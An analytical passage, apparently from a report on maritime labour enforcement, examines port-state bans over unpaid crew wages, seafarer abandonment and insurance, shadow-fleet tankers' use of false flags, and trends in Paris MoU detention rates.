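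In less than two months in 2026, Australia barred three Liberian-flagged ships over wages. Inspectors boarded all three in Newcastle, a coal port north of Sydney.

In the first case, the *Ocean Bright*, AMSA (2026) investigated a complaint that the crew had gone two months without pay and found that eight seafarers were owed US$46,334. Inspectors recorded 18 faults, four of them serious enough for detention. AMSA released the ship once the owner had corrected them, and barred it until 4 September. The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Chinese Bulker for Nonpayment of Crew Wages* (2026) reports that the ship was 20 years old and that Chinese buyers had acquired it only in November 2025. A later article, The Maritime Executive's *Australia Bans Chinese-Owned Bulker for Unpaid Crew Wages* (2026), puts the debt at just over US$32,000. That is roughly what A$46,334 was worth, so one of the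 accounts may have the wrong currency.

In April, inspectors found that the crew of the *BBG Wuzhou* had gone almost seven months without pay and did not have enough food or free drinking water. AMSA (2026) barred the ship until 4 October and put the unpaid wages at A$68,994.15. That is about A$9,900 a month, too little to be the full wages of a crew on a ship of nearly 82,000 deadweight tons, so the company had probably paid part of the wages or left only some of the seafarers unpaid.

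AMSA then banned the *FPMC B Forever* for about three months from 23 April. Its operator, Formosa Plastics Marine Corporation, had underpaid the crew by almost A$15,000 and charged them for drinking water, according to AMSA (2026). AMSA first gave the ban's end date as 4 October, then corrected it to 28 July, as Baird Maritime's *Australian authorities issue ban on Liberian-flagged bulker for labour violations* (2026) notes.

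| Ship | Unpaid wages | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| *MSXT Emily* (2023) | about A$76,890 | 12 months |
| *BBG Wuzhou* (2026) | A$68,994 | 6 months |
| *Ocean Bright* (2026) | US$46,334 | 6 months |
| *FPMC B Forever* (2026) | almost A$15,000 | 3 months |

The length of the bans roughly follows the amount owed, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. AMSA banned the *MSXT Emily* for twice as long as the *BBG Wuzhou* over a similar debt, perhaps because someone had forged the crew's signatures and pressed them to accept lower pay. AMSA's announcements give no scale for the length of a ban. A published scale would help honest owners see what ban to expect for a breach and make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge, but it would also help dishonest owners calculate more exactly whether a breach was worth the ban.

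### When underpaying a crew is worth the risk

Economists often treat a decision to break a rule as a gamble. On that view, a breach pays on average if

S > p × L

Suppose a shipowner saves an amount S through a breach and loses an amount L if a port State catches it, which happens with probability p. The breach is unprofitable when p is above the break-even chance, S divided by L.

For the *BBG Wuzhou*, S was A$68,994. The value used here for L, A$2 million for a six-month ban, is an assumption. AMSA says only that some operators face losses of "millions of dollars", and it has an interest in making bans sound expensive. With these figures, the break-even chance of getting caught is 68,994 divided by 2,000,000, or about 3.4 per cent, so an owner who expected to get caught less than once in 29 attempts would profit on average.

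Most owners who get caught must also pay the wages. Adding A$68,994 to the loss lowers the break-even chance slightly, to 3.3 per cent.

The assumed cost of the ban matters much more. A banned ship can work elsewhere, so its owner loses only the difference between what the ship would have earned in Australia and what it earns on other routes. If a ship makes A$20,000 a day carrying Australian coal and could make A$18,000 a day on other cargoes, six months' exclusion would cost its owner about A$360,000. The owner of a ship that rarely visits Australia might lose A$50,000 on a single cancelled voyage. The table uses these assumed costs and includes repayment of the wages.

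| Ship | Assumed cost of the ban | Break-even chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on Australian cargoes | A$2,000,000 | 3.3% |
| Often visits, but has nearly as good work elsewhere | A$360,000 | 16.1% |
| Rarely visits | A$50,000 | 58.0% |

A ship that rarely visits is also less likely to get caught. If officers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the underpayment on each visit, a ship that calls monthly for seven months has a 30 per cent chance of being caught, while one that calls once has a 5 per cent chance. On these figures, underpaying the crew is a bad bet for both ships that visit regularly and a very good one for the ship that comes once.

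A strict port State can therefore discipline ships that need its trade but has little effect on the rest. Japan received AMSA's notice about the *MSXT Emily*, but an Australian ban does not keep a ship out of Japanese ports. A joint ban by many countries would be a heavier penalty for a ship that rarely visits any one of them, which is the main advantage of the Paris region's joint bans.

The chance of getting caught is unknown because nobody knows how many ships underpay their crews. The Maritime Executive reports that AMSA barred eight ships in 2023 and four in 2024, counting bans for all reasons, and then none for 15 months until the *Ocean Bright*. An owner who looked at that record early in 2026 could easily have thought a ban was unlikely. Complaints from unpaid crews make detection more likely.

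The calculation also assumes that the owner intends never to pay the wages. An owner who pays seven months late saves only the interest. If the debt grew evenly to A$68,994 over seven months and the owner would otherwise have borrowed at 10 per cent a year, the saving is about A$2,000. Hardly any solvent company would risk a detention for that. Long delays in paying wages may therefore be a sign that the company has run out of money, and threatening such an owner with further losses has little effect.

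### When the owner walks away

Detention works only if the owner wants the ship back. Suppose an old cargo ship is worth US$600,000 as scrap and the company that owns it owes banks and suppliers US$900,000. A port detains the ship until the owner spends US$150,000 on repairs and pays the crew US$70,000. If the owner spends this US$220,000, the company gets back a ship whose whole value its creditors can claim. Unless the ship can earn good money soon, the owner does better to abandon it. The company usually has no other assets, so the crew can collect only from the ship.

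Detention can make the crew's position worse. The ship stays in port with them on board, and food and fuel run down. Port authorities often insist that some of the crew stay to keep the ship safe, and seafarers may fear losing their wages if they go home.

The Convention counts a seafarer as abandoned if the owner, in breach of the Convention or the employment agreement, does any of the following:

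- fails to pay for the seafarer's journey home;
- leaves the seafarer without necessary maintenance and support, such as food, water, fuel and medical care;
- otherwise cuts ties with the seafarer, which includes failing to pay wages for at least two months.

The crew of the *Ocean Bright* had reached the two-month mark for unpaid wages when they complained. A wage dispute and an abandonment can therefore look the same until a port State demands payment.

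Detention is an administrative order that keeps a ship in place until it meets the rules. If detention doesn't recover the crew's wages, a court can arrest the ship, which means seizing it as security for debts, and can sell it to pay them. Most maritime countries rank seafarers' wages ahead of most other debts, including the bank's mortgage.

An Australian court arrested the *Yangtze Fortune* over commercial debts and wages on 2 December 2022. AMSA reported the crew as abandoned on 5 January 2023, its first such notice. The seafarers went home on 23 January and had received all their wages by 5 June, six months after the arrest. This was a good result for an abandonment case, but it required a functioning court and would have been harder to achieve if the ship had been worth less than the costs of keeping and selling it.

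### Insurance for abandoned crews

The 2014 amendments to the Convention try to provide money that does not depend on the owner or the value of the ship. Flag States must ensure that each ship has financial security, normally an insurance policy, and a ship that needs a maritime labour certificate must also carry proof of the security. Standard A2.5.2 gives the seafarer direct access to the provider, which must cover:

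- up to four months of unpaid wages, and up to four months of other entitlements under the contract;
- the journey home, normally by air, and other reasonable expenses;
- food, water, accommodation, fuel and medical care until the seafarer reaches home.

The provider must give the flag State at least 30 days' notice to cancel the policy before it expires. After paying, the provider can try to recover the money from the owner.

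The four-month limit keeps premiums down and gives seafarers a reason to claim early, but it leaves those who wait longer only partly covered. A seafarer on US$1,500 a month who has gone nine months without pay is owed US$13,500. The insurer covers US$6,000, and the seafarer has to pursue the owner or the ship for the other US$7,500. Crews often wait because the owner keeps promising to pay and a claim may end any chance of another contract.

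Insurers can also cause delay. An Indian seafarer on the *Eleen Armonia*, off Nigeria, told the ITF that the ship's insurer had offered to help in December 2025 and then waited for the company's permission, which the Convention does not require (*Seafarer abandonment crisis*, ITF, 2026). This is one side's account, but an insurer that wants to keep an owner's business has a reason to wait.

Some ships carry certificates for insurance that does not exist. In 2026 Spain detained the *Lady Mina* in Las Palmas after a report from the ITF, whose *Abandoned and unpaid* describes a certificate of financial security that appeared to be fraudulent. After several days of negotiation the owner paid two of the crew and sent them home. On 9 July six others were still on board, owed US$68,000 in wages, and the ITF was helping them to have the ship arrested. The same owner had abandoned an earlier crew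 on the ship in Algeria in 2024. An officer who only checks that a certificate is on board would miss a forgery, but could usually detect it by calling the named insurer.

### How many crews owners abandon

The ILO and the International Maritime Organization keep a joint public database of abandonments. A government or a body such as the ITF reports a case, and the flag State, port State, insurer, company and crew can then add their accounts. The database marks each case as resolved, disputed, inactive or unresolved. It alerts governments to a case but cannot force anyone to pay.

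The ITF compiles the yearly figures and itself reported 400 of the 410 ships in 2025. It has counted the seafarers only since 2022.

| Year | Ships | Seafarers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42 | – |
| 2020 | 85 | – |
| 2021 | 95 | – |
| 2022 | 118 | 1,835 |
| 2023 | 132 | 1,983 |
| 2024 | 312 | 4,726 |
| 2025 | 410 | 6,223 |

Better reporting could explain part of the rise, since nearly all the reports come from one organisation and depend on how many crews know to call it. The figures may still be too low, because they exclude crews that nobody reports.

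Ships under flags of convenience made up 337 of the 410 abandoned ships, or 82 per cent. The ITF estimates that such ships make up about 30 per cent of a world fleet of 100,000. On those figures, owners abandoned about 11 in every 1,000 ships under flags of convenience and one in every 1,000 others. However, the ITF itself decides which flags count as flags of convenience, and the other 70 per cent of the fleet may include many small ships that never leave home waters and that the ITF seldom hears about.

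Abandonment also varies widely among flags of convenience. Tanzania, Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Comoros, Palau and Cameroon, all on the Paris MoU's black list, together had 148 abandoned ships, or 36 per cent of the total. Liberia, which has the world's largest fleet, had 17. Panama had the most of any single flag, at 68. The flag was unknown in 46 cases. As with detention rates, the worst results are concentrated in a few small registries.

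Owners owed abandoned crews US$25.8 million in 2025. The ITF recovered US$16.5 million of it, or 64 per cent, compared with US$13.5 million in 2024, a figure from the ITF (2025). The average debt for each abandoned seafarer was a little over US$4,100, which would be several months' pay for many of them. Recovery of the money does not mean that most cases end well. At the start of 2026 the ITF classed 163 of its cases as resolved, 176 as unresolved, 67 as disputed and five as inactive. (These add up to 411, although it gives the total as 400.)

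The insurer was unknown for 192 of the 410 ships, or 47 per cent. Some of these ships may have been insured, but a crew cannot use its right to claim directly from an insurer that nobody can identify. The insurance requirement therefore seems to fail most often on the ships whose crews need it.

India, whose 1,125 abandoned seafarers were the largest national group, has tried to limit repeat offenders' supply of crew. In September 2025 its shipping directorate named 86 ships linked to repeated abandonment and told Indian recruitment agencies to stop finding crews for them. An agency that disobeys can lose its licence. Owners can still hire in other countries, but the measure affects even ships that never visit an Indian port.

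### The *Mister Yunis*

Eleven seafarers on the *Mister Yunis*, a Comoros-flagged ship, spent much of 2025 and early 2026 in Tuzla, a port near Istanbul. The joint database dates their abandonment from 1 June 2025. The ITF reported the case on 15 September. By then the crew had gone five months without pay, and the master and chief engineer had finished their contracts but could not go home. Nobody had applied to an insurer, and the entry gives no dates for any insurance certificate. Abandoned Seafarers' *Mister Yunis abandoned in Tuzla, Türkiye (2025)*, on a website that republishes database entries, describes what happened next.

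On 5 March 2026 the master told the authorities that he had received no salary. Six days later the company sent him US$7,150, which it described as half of what it owed him, and promised to pay the rest when a replacement took over. The company then accused him of making a false report and demanded that he correct it, although he had written it before the payment. The company said local authorities were detaining the ship at the time.

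On 20 March the master wrote that everyone had received their wages in full and gone home. On 26 March the ITF agreed that all 11 were home, but said that two Ukrainians had been paid in full while the Indian seafarers had left without their wages and the union had paid for their travel. It marked the case as disputed.

India's shipping directorate reported in July that the company had settled the wages and that documents proved it. Its information came through the recruitment agency, which on 16 March had asked the ITF to close the case, four days before the master said in a letter that the crew had been paid. An agency that placed seafarers on such a ship has its own reasons to want the case closed. The master's letter also deserves some caution, since the company had recently made half his pay conditional on his leaving and had pressed him to withdraw an earlier complaint.

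The crew got home almost ten months after the date of abandonment, and the database still lists the case as disputed. Bank statements from the Indian seafarers would probably settle the dispute, but no one in the process is responsible for requesting them.

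## Catching ships that avoid inspection

Detentions, bans and insurance claims help a crew only if the ship enters a port whose officers are willing to act. An owner who wants to avoid inspection can change the ship's flag or certifier, keep it away from strict ports, claim a registration it does not have, or hide where it has been. Owners of tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions on Russia, Iran and Venezuela do all of these, on a scale large enough to measure. They do so to evade sanctions rather than labour law, but the same methods would work for an owner who doesn't pay the crew.

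### Changing flag or certifier

A laxer registry demands fewer surveys and repairs, which is one reason to move a ship there. But in the Paris MoU region, a black-listed flag can bring more frequent inspections. An owner who mainly wants fewer port inspections would do better with a flag that has a better record, if one will accept the ship.

*Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) examined changes of flag and classification society using six years of inspection records for 7,500 ships. It estimated the chances of the two changes together, because an owner may decide on both at once. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change, and so were ships that had changed before. Owners dodging inspection could produce this pattern, but so could good registries and societies expelling poor ships. The records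 also predate the Paris MoU's current risk profile, which scores the managing company, so a change of flag probably hides less now than it did then.

Inspections may lead owners to choose a foreign flag, but port authorities also consider the flag when they choose ships to inspect, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Fan, Luo and Yin (2014, *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections*) therefore estimated both relationships together, using inspection records from Europe, the Asia-Pacific region and the Indian Ocean. They found that inspections made owners more likely to leave their national flag. Part of the effect came through factors such as age, which raise a ship's priority for inspection. One plausible explanation is that the owner of an old ship gains little from keeping a stricter and more expensive flag if officers will often board the ship anyway.

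Port authorities can easily see an openly registered change of flag. A ship keeps the same IMO identification number for life, so an officer who searches by that number can find the ship's record under earlier names and flags. The ship also gets a new radio identity number with each flag, and the first three digits identify the country.

Changing certifier can also improve a ship's risk score. A 15-year-old bulk carrier with a medium-risk black-listed flag and a certifier (its "recognised organisation") rated low for performance has five points. That makes it high risk, so officers must inspect it every six months. If the owner switches to a certifier rated medium, the ship has four points and can go up to a year between inspections. Few ships can gain this way, because the Paris MoU rated only three of 32 recognised organisations low in 2025 and none very low. The larger benefit may be a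 more lenient surveyor, which would affect the score only after other ships with the same certifier did badly in port inspections.

### Staying away from strict ports

A ship can avoid the Paris region's inspectors by never calling at a port there. Sabine Knapp, who studies port inspections, told TradeWinds that some of the highest-risk ships end up in the Indian Ocean because better-regulated areas such as Europe and the United States force them out. This is an expert's observation rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the large regional differences in some flags' detention rates.

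Such a ship may still pass close to Europe. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial sea, so a coastal State cannot normally stop a passing tanker to check its wage accounts. The Paris MoU's inspection system is based on port calls and has no equivalent for ships in transit.

The Paris MoU's governing committee discussed both avoidance and fraud when it met in Glasgow in May 2026. According to Maritime Professional (2026), the committee developed guidance for officers on different kinds of suspect ship because a growing number of ships have fraudulent registrations and certificates. For ships that deliberately stay away, it acknowledged the "inherent limitations" of port State control and called for more international cooperation and information exchange. The guidance should help officers when a suspect ship is in port, but the call for cooperation gives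 nobody a new power over ships that stay at sea.

Russia and China, whose ports these ships do visit, have both ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, so Article V(7) binds their port officers as much as Dutch ones. But a government that depends on a tanker to export its oil has little reason to detain it over the crew's hours of rest.

### The fleet that carries sanctioned oil

Journalists and governments call these tankers the shadow fleet or dark fleet, but the term has no official definition. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) lists the usual features: sanctioned cargo, hidden ownership, old ships, concealed movements, and no cover from the main group of shipowners' mutual insurers. The fleet had perhaps 200 ships before December 2022, when Western governments capped the price at which their companies could help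 ship Russian oil. In August 2025, the shipbroker BRS counted 1,140 tankers in the fleet, more than 18 per cent of the world's oil tankers.

Other counts differ mainly because they include different ships. A Ukrainian government register listed 1,404 vessels in May 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says* (2026). The analytics company Windward has given a figure as high as 1,942. *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), from the think tank Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), used a list of 590 ships that had carried Russian oil between January 2024 and September 2025. A figure of 1,100 to 1,400 is reasonable for the whole fleet, but no count is precise enough to show a change of a few per cent.

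*Flags of Deceit* (Brunila, 2026) traced the flags of 797 sanctioned ships. Half had flown at least three earlier flags. To show which flags ships left and joined, the study divided each ship's moves among its flags. For a ship with three earlier flags and one current flag, each earlier flag counted as a third of a departure. The table gives the rounded totals.

| Flag | Arrivals | Departures |
|---|---|---|
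| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Oman | 14 | 0 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |
| Cyprus | 0 | 20 |

Ships left most of the well-regarded open registries for Russia and for registries with weaker oversight, while Panama both gained and lost many. The data do not record the order of a ship's earlier flags, so a move cannot be linked to a particular sanction or inspection. Some ships left because of ordinary sales, especially by Greek and German owners.

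CREA's work gives clearer evidence of when ships change flag. CREA found that 134 ships changed registry within three months of being sanctioned by the EU, the US or the UK, according to GTR's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil*. The Maritime Executive's *CREA: Europe is Getting Results With Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships* reports that 72 sanctioned tankers that later joined the Russian register changed flag once every three to four months after sanctions, about three times as often as before. At that rate, a ship could pass through two or three registries before a flag State's first annual survey.

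### False and lapsed registrations

An owner whom no registry will accept can fake a registration. The ship carries a certificate that the named country never issued, sometimes bought from a fake registry website. In other cases the registration was genuine, but the registry has since removed the ship and the master still shows the old papers. An officer can check either kind of certificate with the country's maritime authority or the IMO's database.

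Malawi is landlocked and has no ship registry, but 24 sanctioned tankers carried Russian oil under its flag after June 2025, according to GTR. Malawi's government asked the IMO to act against "the fraudsters". The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadow Fleet Increases False Flags to Evade Sanctions* describes similar frauds involving 73 ships in Guyana's name and 15 in Sint Maarten's.

CREA has tracked the number of ships carrying Russian fossil fuels under false flags. The December 2024 figure is calculated from CREA's statement that the number had grown sixfold by September 2025.

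| Month | Ships under false flags |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 15 |
| September 2025 | 90 |
| October 2025 | 101 |
| June 2026 | 45 |
| July 2026 | 46 |
| August 2026 | 45 |

CREA's count of falsely flagged tankers fell by more than half in eight months and then stopped falling. Windward found no falsely flagged tankers loading Russian oil in the two months to early September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026), a summary on an anonymously run tracking website. Both findings may be correct, because CREA's count can include ships that are waiting, unloading or sailing empty.

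A ship flying a false flag has no nationality, which the delegates of 1958 had tried to prevent. Its crew has no flag state to hear complaints, inspect the cabins or make the owner insure their wages. CREA also considers the insurance of any falsely flagged ship void.

### Switching off or faking position signals

Large ships must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity, position and draught, which is how deep they sit in the water. A crew can switch it off before visiting a sanctioned port, or send false coordinates. Brunila notes that a crew can also change the ship's radio identity number or broadcast several numbers from different devices.

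Analysts can often detect the deception by comparing a ship's signals with other evidence. A satellite image may show empty water where a tanker's signal places it at anchor. If a tanker's signal disappears near an oil terminal and returns two days later with the ship sitting several metres deeper, the ship has almost certainly loaded cargo. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) used position signals and draught in this way to examine the voyages of the *Midag*, a sanctioned tanker.

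Jamming and poor reception also cause gaps in a ship's signal, so a missing signal is a reason to ask questions but is weak evidence by itself. In the Paris MoU region, erratic navigation can lead to an additional inspection, but only if the ship comes into port. Insurers, banks and cargo buyers can ask about the gap wherever the ship is.

### What happens to the crews

The evidence on these ships is much more about their oil than about their crews. Abandonment figures by flag do not show how many of the abandoned ships carried sanctioned cargo, though several registries that accepted these tankers, including those of Cameroon, the Comoros and Palau, also have many abandoned crews. An owner who earns well from sanctioned oil can afford to pay wages, and may have to pay more to find a crew willing to take the risk, so it would be wrong to assume that most of these seafarers go unpaid.

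Crews on ships that avoid inspection have very little protection if something goes wrong. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001 and loaded with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran onto rocks in an Omani marine reserve. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that its registered owner had already dissolved, its flag State had suspended the registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward. A seafarer owed four months' wages on that ship would have found no help from the owner, the flag State or an insurer.

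Enforcement can also punish the crew without reaching the owner. After France intercepted the tanker *Boracay* off Saint-Nazaire in September 2025, a court sentenced the captain in his absence to a year in prison. The ship was out of service for two months and returned in January 2026 with a new name and the Russian flag.

### Boarding ships at sea

Governments have looked for ways to reach these ships outside port. The measures they have taken or considered act at different points.

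| Measure | Acts on | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Boarding and detention | The ship | A genuine flag, or a naval escort |
| Sanctions on named ships | The ship | Buyers and ports that ignore the sanctions |
| Striking ships off a register | The registry | Another registry, or a false flag |
| Sanctions on registration companies | The registry | A registry that the State runs itself |
| Price cap and import bans | The cargo | Buyers in other countries |
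| Sanctions on insurers, or a duty to insure | Insurance | Insurers beyond Western control, or forged policies |

Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality. A false flag therefore gives foreign navies a right to board that they would not otherwise have. European and British authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026.

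Boarding a ship is easier than detaining it. On 13 November 2026 the EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean, IRINI, boarded the *Midag*, confirmed that its flag was false and let it continue. A ship-tracking website had listed it under the flag of Zimbabwe, which is landlocked. According to The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026), IRINI has no port of its own for detained ships and relies on member States to take them in and bear the cost. Of nearly 600 Russian tankers then under EU sanctions, 442 passed through IRINI's area in 2025. By early November 2026 the mission had boarded ships six times to check their flags.

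The EU has since extended these checks to the Indian Ocean. On 1 December it announced that a naval force had boarded a tanker in the Arabian Sea and found it had no flag (PortNews, *EU expands Russian shadow fleet crackdown with first Indian Ocean tanker boarding*, 2026). Three days later, France, Britain and more than 20 other countries agreed to step up boardings and inspections (gCaptain, *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings*, 2026).

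Owners had already begun to avoid boardings by registering their ships in Russia. The Russian flag gives a ship a real nationality, so other states can no longer justify boarding it on suspicion of statelessness. CREA counted 107 tankers that joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026. Russian warships have also begun to escort tankers through the Baltic and the English Channel, which makes stopping them more dangerous.

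Russia gives up some protection when these ships take its flag. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from an Estonian research institute, points out that the fleet originally avoided the Russian flag to shield Moscow from direct responsibility. In February 2026 Windward expected at least 120 more falsely flagged and sanctioned tankers to move to Russia within months, according to Schuler (2026). New registrations fell far short of that rate, dropping from 25 ships in December 2025 to 17 in January and three in June. The Maritime Executive attributes the slowdown mainly to a draft decree that would cap the age of ships Russia accepts. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from a British defence institute, suggests that Russia is reluctant to take in the whole fleet.

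On paper, the Russian flag protects seafarers better than a forged one, because Russia has duties under the Convention. But when the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean in March 2026, Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

### Pressure on registries, insurers and cargo

Some open registries have removed ships under pressure from sanctioning governments. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned tanker, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds after May 2025, according to CREA findings reported in Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026). CREA's *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reports that Cameroon, which had become the second-largest registry for sanctioned Russian tankers,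 reduced its total from 143 in March 2026 to 116 in June.

These removals backfired at first, because many of the ships turned to false flags, but they also made boarding lawful. Pressure on registries and ships therefore worked better together than either would have alone, until Russia offered its own flag.

Governments can also act against the businesses that sell registrations. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports EU sanctions on a company that ran registrations for the Comoros and the Gambia. Such a company may care more about access to banks than a small flag State does about its place on a port inspection list. Sanctions can shut down one seller, but others may take its place. Six registries with no ships in the Russian oil trade before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine each had at least ten by September 2025.

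The United States considered acting against flags of convenience more generally. In May 2025 its Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates international shipping to and from American ports, published *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), opening an inquiry into whether foreign registries' laws or shipowners' competitive methods were creating unfavourable conditions in American trade. A 1920 shipping law allows the Commission to respond to such conditions with measures that include fees and limits on voyages, so a finding against a registry could have led to penalties for every ship under its flag.

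The ITF backed the inquiry, and the Commission had received about 40 comments when the comment period closed in August 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025). No findings or penalties appear to have followed. By July 2026 the Commission's chair was concerned with China's detentions of Panama-flagged ships, which Marvin (2026) discusses in *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings*. The detentions followed the dispute over Panama's canal ports and are a reminder that a government can use port inspections to punish a flag State for reasons unrelated to its ships.

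Insurance requirements are another way to control these ships, because a tanker that spills oil can cause damage far beyond its own value. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* argues that the most efficient approach is to encourage flag States to require adequate insurance. This would also help crews if the insurance covered wages and repatriation. But the flag State must be willing to check policies, and the worst ships have chosen flags that are not. Schuler (2026), in *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, describes EU measures from November 2026 that directly target owners, managers, insurers and the financial networks behind them. Sanctions on managers work much like the company score in the Paris risk profile.

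Restrictions on the cargo have raised costs without stopping the trade. A shipbroker told S&P Global in November 2025 that unsanctioned tankers could earn 30 per cent more because they exposed buyers to less legal risk. Still, sanctioned shadow tankers carried 52 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in August 2026, according to CREA's *August 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried another 42 per cent, so even in this trade the two fleets are far from fully separate.

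### A smaller fleet or a separate one

So far, enforcement seems to have separated these ships from the rest of shipping more than it has reduced their number. The number of ships flying false flags fell by 56 between October 2025 and June 2026. Over a longer period, 107 tankers joined the Russian register, and about 60 of them (56 per cent) had previously flown at least one false flag. The two groups may not be exactly the same ships, but much of the fall could be due to ships switching to the Russian flag. In September 2026, 50 Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivered Russian oil, up from 22 a year earlier, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026).

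The operators have also changed. *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (Lin, 2026) reports that Chinese companies' shipments from Russian ports fell from 24.7 million barrels in January 2026 to 20.2 million in June, as registries removed ships. Russian companies' shipments rose from 16.1 million barrels in May to 18.7 million in June. So some foreign operators were deterred, and companies with less to lose in Western markets took over part of their business.

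An ordinary substandard ship probably couldn't do the same as easily as these tankers. They carry a valuable cargo that one government badly needs to export, and that government can supply a flag, open its ports and send warships. An old bulk carrier with an unpaid crew has no such backing. If strict ports refuse it, the owner has to find cargoes in regions where freight may not cover the cost of running the ship, which makes scrapping it more attractive.

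Researchers could find out which outcome is more common by following every ship that the Paris MoU detained in a given year, using IMO numbers, which stay the same when a ship changes its name or flag. After three to five years, each ship would be in a scrapyard, back in the region in better condition, trading elsewhere, or missing from the records. If enforcement shrinks the substandard fleet, a larger share of these ships should have been scrapped or repaired than of undetained ships of the same age and type. If it instead pushes substandard ships into other regions, a larger share should be trading in the Indian Ocean or West Africa with the same faults. Researchers would need position data and satellite images to track ships that avoid inspectors everywhere.

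The comparison group matters because owners keep old ships longer when freight rates are high. CREA estimates that the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised Russia's seaborne oil and gas revenue by €31 billion in six months of 2026, so few tanker owners had reason to scrap a ship that could still carry oil. To assess labour conditions, researchers would also need wage claims and crew interviews from the ports where the displaced ships now trade, since an owner can repair a ship's hull and still underpay its crew.

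## Judging whether enforcement has improved conditions

Showing that port inspections have made seafarers' lives better requires evidence that conditions on board improved, that inspections caused the improvement, and that it reached ships under flags of convenience. No published study appears to have shown all three for labour conditions. The evidence is fairly good on accidents, mixed on whether owners keep faults fixed, and poor on wages and rest. Each source also measures something narrower than a crew's overall living and working conditions.

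| Evidence | What it measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection records | Faults that officers found | Officers choose which ships to visit and what to check |
| Repeat inspections of one ship | Whether faults disappear or return | Ships that leave the region drop out |
| Accident and insurance data | Losses at sea | Underpaying a crew need not cause an accident |
| Recovered wages and abandonment reports | Disputes that somebody reported | Both rise when more crews ask for help |
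| Surveys and fieldwork | What seafarers experience | Samples rarely represent the whole fleet |

### A rising detention rate

In 2025, officers in the Paris region found faults in 9,879 of 16,474 inspections, or 60 per cent. The detention rate was 4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024 and 3.81 per cent in 2023. The Paris MoU also gives 3.86 per cent for 2023, apparently after correcting the data. The table uses the corrected rates. Bans rose to 19, from 15 in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2024*.

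| Year | Inspections | Faults per inspection | Detentions | Detention rate | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17,849 | 2.4 | 691 | 3.87% | 21 |
| 2019 | 17,918 | 2.2 | 536 | 2.99% | 25 |
| 2020 | 13,169 | 2.2 | 387 | 2.94% | 10 |
| 2022 | 17,307 | 2.8 | 739 | 4.27% | 12 |
| 2023 | 16,779 | 2.8 | 647 | 3.86% | 11 |
| 2024 | 16,509 | 3.0 | 666 | 4.03% | 15 |
| 2025 | 16,474 | 3.1 | 688 | 4.18% | 19 |

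The rise since 2023 is too small to mean much, because with about 16,500 inspections a year, chance alone would produce one that large roughly one time in seven. The rise since 2019 is far too large to be chance, but the rate was low that year, and the 2016 rate was not much lower than it is now.

The choice of starting year can make the trend look alarming. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports that Survitec, which sells marine safety equipment, calculated a rise of about 70 per cent in detentions under the main inspection regimes in five years. Detentions under the Paris MoU rose by 78 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, and there were three fewer detentions in 2025 than in 2016. RightShip, which vets ships for their customers, reports in *The Inspection Iceberg* that officers worldwide detained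 ships in 3.6 per cent of more than 77,400 inspections in 2025.

Faults per inspection have risen more steadily than detentions, possibly because ships are in worse condition. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) analysed 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015. Officers detained 0.9 per cent of ships up to about five years old and 8.5 per cent of those over 30, so the detention rate will rise if owners keep old ships in service for longer. *On ship Detentions* (2023) suggests that owners may also take more chances when freight rates are high. Owners then lose more income while a ship is in a repair yard, so they have a reason to postpone the work and hope that no officer notices.

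Better targeting would also raise the detention rate. Suppose officers detain high-risk ships in 15 per cent of inspections and all others in 3 per cent. If high-risk ships go from 5 to 15 per cent of inspections, the overall detention rate rises from 3.6 to 4.8 per cent, even though conditions on board have not changed.

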